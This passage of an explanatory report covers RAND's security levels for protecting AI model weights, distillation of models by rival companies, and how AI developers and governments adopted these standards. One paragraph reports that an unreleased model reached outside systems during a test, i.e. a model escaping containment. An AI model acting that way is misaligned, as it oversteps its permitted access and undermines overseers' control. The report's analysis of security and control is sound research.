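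The report is also inconsistent about how many vectors only states can use. Nevo and colleagues count eight in the main text and about a dozen in the summary, while their scores imply nine. This makes little practical difference, but it is a reminder that the scores are approximate. They may also be out of date, since the researchers marked seven vectors as liable to change very quickly, including deceiving employees, cracking passwords and all five attacks specific to AI.

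Nevo and colleagues warn that the levels are not a complete standard or a compliance test. A company could adopt nearly every measure on the SL3 list and still have its weights stolen through one forgotten backup. The report also doesn't specify which models need which level. AI companies and governments now use the levels as a shared yardstick, which makes these warnings easy to overlook.

Some of the people involved in the report had a stake in its conclusions. Dan Lahav, the only author from outside RAND, heads Pattern Labs, a security company that could benefit if AI developers spend more on protection. The report discloses his affiliation. Interviewees from AI companies had mixed interests, since their employers would have to pay for the measures but their security teams might get larger budgets.

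The higher levels would also slow a company down. SL4 would reduce productivity and convenience more than the levels below it. At SL5, engineers could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault. The experts disagreed most about measures of this kind, and the report doesn't estimate how much money or time they would take. A company racing its competitors therefore has a strong reason to stop at SL3, even if it believes states want its models.

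### Copying a model without stealing it

A competitor can also learn from a model's answers without obtaining its weights. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, defined distillation as prompting one model for outputs that can be used to train another. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters article published by AsiaOne, describes an early Chinese example. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

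Nevo and colleagues included distillation among their 38 vectors, with scores of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. Defences therefore begin at SL3, where the company limits how many requests each account can make and blocks suspicious requests. The limit is easy to get around by using many accounts. Toner cites a report by Anthropic that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which might not look unusual for a busy customer.

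In September 2026, three US security agencies made a broader accusation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, they had taken billions of tokens (pieces of text) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly hid behind intermediaries known as "transfer stations" to get past geographic restrictions. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. They advised American developers to look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers.

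Some of the agencies' dates are inconsistent with the models' release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. Later versions of V3 might explain part of the discrepancy. The discrepancy is a reason for caution about the details, but it doesn't disprove the general accusation, which matches what American companies had already reported.

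China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson described distillation as a common and neutral technique and said that some American companies had used it on Chinese models. A foreign ministry spokesperson, quoted in Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026), had not read the reports but attributed China's progress to its own efforts and open cooperation. Neither ministry addressed the alleged use of intermediaries.

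The two governments agree that distillation can be legitimate. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, has called it a "vital part" of creating open models, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. The dispute is about scale, deception and breaches of the American companies' terms of use.

It is also unclear how much Chinese developers gain. AsiaOne reports that a US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason China is catching up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. In the LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) also list smuggled computing power and espionage among the ways China benefits from American AI. They prioritise distillation because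 its effect may be large and it is comparatively fixable. *AI Distillation Attacks*, in which the think tank IAPS argues for government action, describes the companies' own defences as necessary but insufficient. CNAS (2026), another think tank, reports that a House committee unanimously approved a bill against such copying in April 2026.

Distillation considerably undermines weight security as a way to preserve a commercial or national lead. Even if a company reached SL5, its rivals could catch up by training their own models on answers they buy from it. Weight security is more useful for keeping dangerous capabilities away from attackers. Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, and outsiders can't distill a model they can't use, so anyone who wants a model that its developer considers too dangerous to release still has to steal it.

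### Protecting know-how

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the 2024 method to the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper, which thieves can take without the weights. It cites research showing that such advances halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief with enough computing power, data and engineers could use a stolen training method to improve every model they build afterwards, while stolen weights would give them only one working model.

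A workshop in May 2025 and follow-up work with 20 experts produced a list of 44 attack vectors for stealing a company's know-how. Most come from the 2024 report. Six are new, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing information out of an employee in conversation, and getting it from a former employee. Distillation is not on the list. The five "insight security levels" (ISL1 to ISL5) are meant to protect against the same five classes of attacker as the levels for weights, and they add to the measures that protect the weights. A company may aim for different levels for its weights and its know-how.

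Know-how is harder to guard because it can't all be kept in one place. At SL2, a company can ban weights from laptops, but its researchers need their own methods to work. The same idea may exist in code, in slides and in the memories of everyone who worked on it. Know-how can also leak faster. A terabyte of weights takes time to move, but some of the most valuable ideas in AI are short enough to leak in an overheard phone call. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

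Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly recommend dividing up sensitive knowledge so that no single leak reveals everything. At ISL2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. ISL3 introduces formal compartments with lists of authorised people, and ISL4 adds encryption between them. At ISL5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, remote work on the protected methods ends, and staff face travel restrictions and may live on site. Intelligence experts mostly considered strong physical protection essential against states, while some experts from conventional cybersecurity doubted it was worth the cost. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that strict separation would be especially difficult in AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

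## What AI companies and governments did with the reports

AI companies have had to decide for themselves which models need which security level, because Nevo and colleagues did not say. They have done this in their frontier safety frameworks, published policies that state which safeguards a model needs once it reaches given capabilities. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a blog post for the research organisation GovAI.

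A company can cite RAND's report or use its terms without committing to any of its security levels, and it can commit to a level without showing outsiders that it has reached it. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both use RAND's levels in their frameworks but heavily qualify the commitments they attach to them. Neither has publicly demonstrated that it meets a particular RAND level.

### How a level becomes a commitment

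Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) makes the fullest use of RAND's levels. The company defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and recommends a security level for each.

| What the model can do | Recommended security | DeepMind's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | SL2+ | The people it would help most are unlikely to be capable thieves |
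| Help substantially with high-impact cyberattacks | SL2+ | Automated defences could adapt after a theft |
| Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | SL2+ | The harm would develop slowly, and society could respond |
| Substantially accelerate AI progress | SL3 | A thief could use it to build more powerful models |
| Do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost | SL4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon build far more capable systems |

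DeepMind tests a new frontier model for biological weapons risk before its first external release. The company sets an "alert threshold" to give itself warning before a model reaches the critical level. When a model crosses that threshold, DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the critical level and plans its response. If the model has reached the critical level, DeepMind recommends SL2+ security for the weights. It also requires, before external release, a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

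SL2+ is DeepMind's addition to RAND's scale. It extends SL2 to protect against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside government. The extra measures may include background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team and round-the-clock incident response.

The recommendation has large exceptions, so DeepMind may not protect a model at the level the table lists for its capabilities. DeepMind can proceed at a lower level if it judges the security adequate, for example because the security matches what other companies apply to similar models. It can also publish the weights if it decides that the benefits outweigh the risks. It says that the frontier AI field as a whole must adopt SL4.

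DeepMind's reason for recommending SL2+ in the biological case is also weak. It argues that the people who would gain most from the model are unlikely to pose a serious theft threat at the level of RAND's OC3. But they could get the model without stealing it themselves if a criminal group or a state took the weights and leaked them, which is how Matheny feared a dangerous model would spread. DeepMind mentions leaks as a danger in the same table, so it must either think them unlikely or give heavy weight to the cost of stronger security.

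The company adopts RAND's goals and principles but not its lists of measures. This is faithful to the report, because the company quotes RAND's warning that the lists are not a compliance regime. But it makes the commitment harder to check, because two companies could both claim to be "aligned with SL3" while taking quite different measures.

DeepMind added security recommendations for each critical capability in February 2025, nine months after its first framework (Google DeepMind, 2025). The April 2026 version raised the recommended security level for misuse risks to SL2+, according to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The article calls this an improvement but notes that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement. DeepMind says that Google subjects its security infrastructure to penetration testing, in which specialists try to break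 in, but the framework doesn't include the results.

### Anthropic's levels

In 2023, before Nevo and colleagues had finished their report for RAND, Anthropic promised a fuller list of its security measures once the report was published. The LessWrong post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* complained that the list had not appeared after the report came out. Anthropic did describe its planned measures in October 2024, which included requiring several people to approve access to weights and planting fake weights as bait for intruders. Anthropic (2026) labels these descriptions non-binding.

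Anthropic calls its current protections AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3. ASL-3 covers fewer insider threats than SL3, which is meant to stop criminal groups and an employee with access. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report puts "sophisticated insiders" outside the scope of ASL-3. It defines them as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights, and these are the employees best placed to steal a model. ASL-3 also excludes state programmes that specifically target the company, and about ten other groups with state-level resources.

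On May 14, 2025, Anthropic widened the exclusion, which until then had explicitly covered only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It also reported on activating ASL-3 that month. Anthropic argued that the biological danger depended on many people having unguarded access, which was more likely to come from a jailbreak (a way of getting around a model's safeguards) than from a theft. This argument has the same weakness as DeepMind's, because one employee who published the weights would give everyone unguarded access.

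Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. But Anthropic says that it cannot commit to following such recommendations alone. For the weapons threshold, it plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and apply them to more kinds of misuse. For the research threshold, it promises exploratory security projects, better monitoring and published risk reports.

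Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy were more demanding. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. According to Williams and Freund, the security now described as RAND SL4 corresponds to the older policy's ASL-4 standard. They add that the old commitment was weaker than many readers thought, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones.

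Anthropic made the change in February 2026 because, it argued, a company that stopped to build better safeguards would fall behind less careful rivals. Williams and Freund largely accept this, though they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises. The argument is strongest when several companies have equally capable models, because a thief who can't get one can steal another, and much weaker for the company in the lead, whose model has no substitute. Anthropic partly recognises this. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. However, it will rarely have such clear evidence.

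In an amended securities filing of November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the research threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Under Anthropic's own recommendation, the industry should now be protecting such models at about SL4.

### What the companies have shown

Anthropic's own publications give more detail about its security than the other evidence described here. Its February 2026 risk report lists ten controls. One requires a second employee to approve access to the weights, much like a measure RAND lists at SL3. Another limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems. RAND puts such limits at SL4, but having some SL4 measures does not put a company at that level. RAND also wants the limits built into hardware, whereas Anthropic describes restrictions on its network.

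Anthropic's next report, in August 2026, again put state attackers out of scope. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic said that no frontier developer could yet stop them. Anthropic also redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which six. Keeping details from attackers is a good reason to redact, but it leaves outsiders with a list of controls and little idea of how well they work.

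Anthropic expects theft to become more attractive as it blocks other ways of obtaining a model's abilities, such as distillation and anonymous use. The August report also described a breach in April 2026, when contractors at data-labelling companies obtained a key that gave them about two weeks of access to several models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview. They did not get the weights. Anthropic shut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it, which it could not have done with a stolen copy of a model.

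The Responsible Scaling Policy provides for outside checks. Anthropic commissions a review roughly every year of whether it has followed the policy's main procedures, but not of whether the safeguards work. Outside experts must also review a risk report if it covers a model past the research threshold and has significant redactions. They see the report with almost nothing removed and publish their views. This could eventually provide better evidence about security than the company's own list, although reviewing a report is a weaker test than trying to steal the weights.

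### Attempts at SL5

SL5, which RAND thought no company could reach in 2024, has influenced research more than policy. Anthropic's safety roadmap includes a project to test what working under extreme security would be like. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments, run workloads in them to measure the lost productivity, and listed the controls it would need. It said it planned to run models for users in isolated environments soon.

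The roadmap does not name RAND, but its content overlaps with RAND's work. An isolated network is the central measure of SL5, and Nevo and colleagues left open how much it would reduce productivity. Anthropic has not published its measurements of this effect, which would be valuable to other developers. It also gave little attention to physical security in the prototype, although SL5 has to withstand attacks such as armed break-ins and the bribing of guards. In October it added physical security at data centres to its goals for July 2027.

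### OpenAI, Meta and xAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, commits the company to security controls for any model that reaches "High" capability in biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, but does not tie those controls to a RAND security level. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized the company for not saying which attackers it expected to withstand. This is a serious omission, because it is hard to judge the controls without that information. The commentary also called for OpenAI to prepare at least for the possibility of needing SL5.

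OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during a test. The main problem in that test was the model getting out, which RAND's levels are less suited to prevent because they are designed mostly to stop people getting in. DeepMind uses RAND's levels for models that might copy themselves elsewhere, but acknowledges that RAND did not design them for such cases.

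Meta and xAI described their security goals in words in their 2025 frameworks, without committing to a numbered level. For a model at its highest risk level, Meta promised to limit access to a small number of experts and to prevent theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. xAI aimed to stop motivated attackers who did not work for a state. These attackers are similar to the ones in RAND's SL3, but xAI's goal has none of RAND's detail.

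Protecting model weights has become a standard part of AI companies' safety policies. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts 11 policies that include it and nine that include capability thresholds. The count doesn't show how strong the protection is or whether a company took the idea from RAND.

### Governments

The European Union came closest to writing a RAND level into its rules. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. The third draft, from March 2025, set RAND's SL3 goal as the minimum for developers of the most capable models. METR included the same minimum in a sample framework for companies. According to METR (2025), an older version of the sample was based on the third draft.

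The final Code, published in July 2025, does not require a specific SL. Each company sets its own security goal by naming the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders and outside attackers not working for a state, which roughly matches RAND's OC3. The Code still matches defences to attackers, but gives companies more freedom to decide how much protection is enough.

American states also let companies choose their security level. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights. It does not prescribe a RAND level, and neither does New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Williams and Freund describe company frameworks as a foundation for both laws and for the EU's rules. If so, a RAND level can become legally binding when a company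 writes it into a framework that the law requires it to follow, which gives a cautious company a reason to call SL4 a recommendation rather than a commitment.

The federal government has mostly dealt with the same problem by other means. A Commerce Department rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export advanced chips and the weights of the most powerful closed models. The threshold for weights was 10^26 training operations, which Matheny had proposed in 2023 and President Biden's executive order had also used. The department announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule. Both the rule and RAND's report deal with weights, but this is poor evidence that the rule came from the report, because export licences govern where a company may send its weights, while the report's security levels concern theft.

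President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres used by the military and intelligence agencies. It did not adopt RAND's SL1 to SL5, but it invited federally funded research centres, several of which RAND runs, to help where appropriate. If the new standards are written, they could lead the government to use RAND's work.

### The biological study in policy

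RAND's biological experiment did not produce a scale that companies could adopt, so its influence is harder to trace. The results came out while governments were deciding whether to restrict open models, whose developers publish the weights. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions at that time. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew.

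RAND's finding of no significant uplift is consistent with that advice, but it supports open models less than it first appears to, because RAND tested chatbots with their safeguards in place. Anyone who downloads a model's open weights can train the model to stop refusing.

OpenAI published a similar comparison in the same month as RAND's final report, too soon for it to have been a response to the findings. OpenAI gave 50 biology experts and 50 students either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Their answers were slightly more accurate than those of the experts without it, by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study addressed two limits of RAND's experiment by using a larger sample and a model without refusals, but like RAND's, it involved no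 laboratory work.

The interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which a panel of experts prepared for governments in May 2024, said that the limited studies available gave no clear evidence that current systems helped malicious actors obtain pathogens more easily than the internet did. This wording accurately reflects how little evidence there was and that it applied to systems of the time. A result about two chatbots from the summer of 2023 does not show that AI in general gives no help with biological weapons.

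Companies still make the same kind of comparison in their frameworks, but their baselines differ. DeepMind measures how much harm a model adds compared with a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a baseline world with only the best AI models of 2023, the year of RAND's experiment. If those models gave attackers little or no help, as RAND's result suggests but cannot prove, the two baselines are almost the same. If they did help, Anthropic's baseline leaves out the danger they had already added.

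Anthropic no longer waits for proof of uplift before applying safeguards. In its roadmap, it describes its most powerful models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use chemical or biological weapons. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues doesn't support so strong a claim, but by the time its results appeared, newer models were more capable than the ones it tested. A company that waited for a conclusive trial would probably have released its next model before the results were in.
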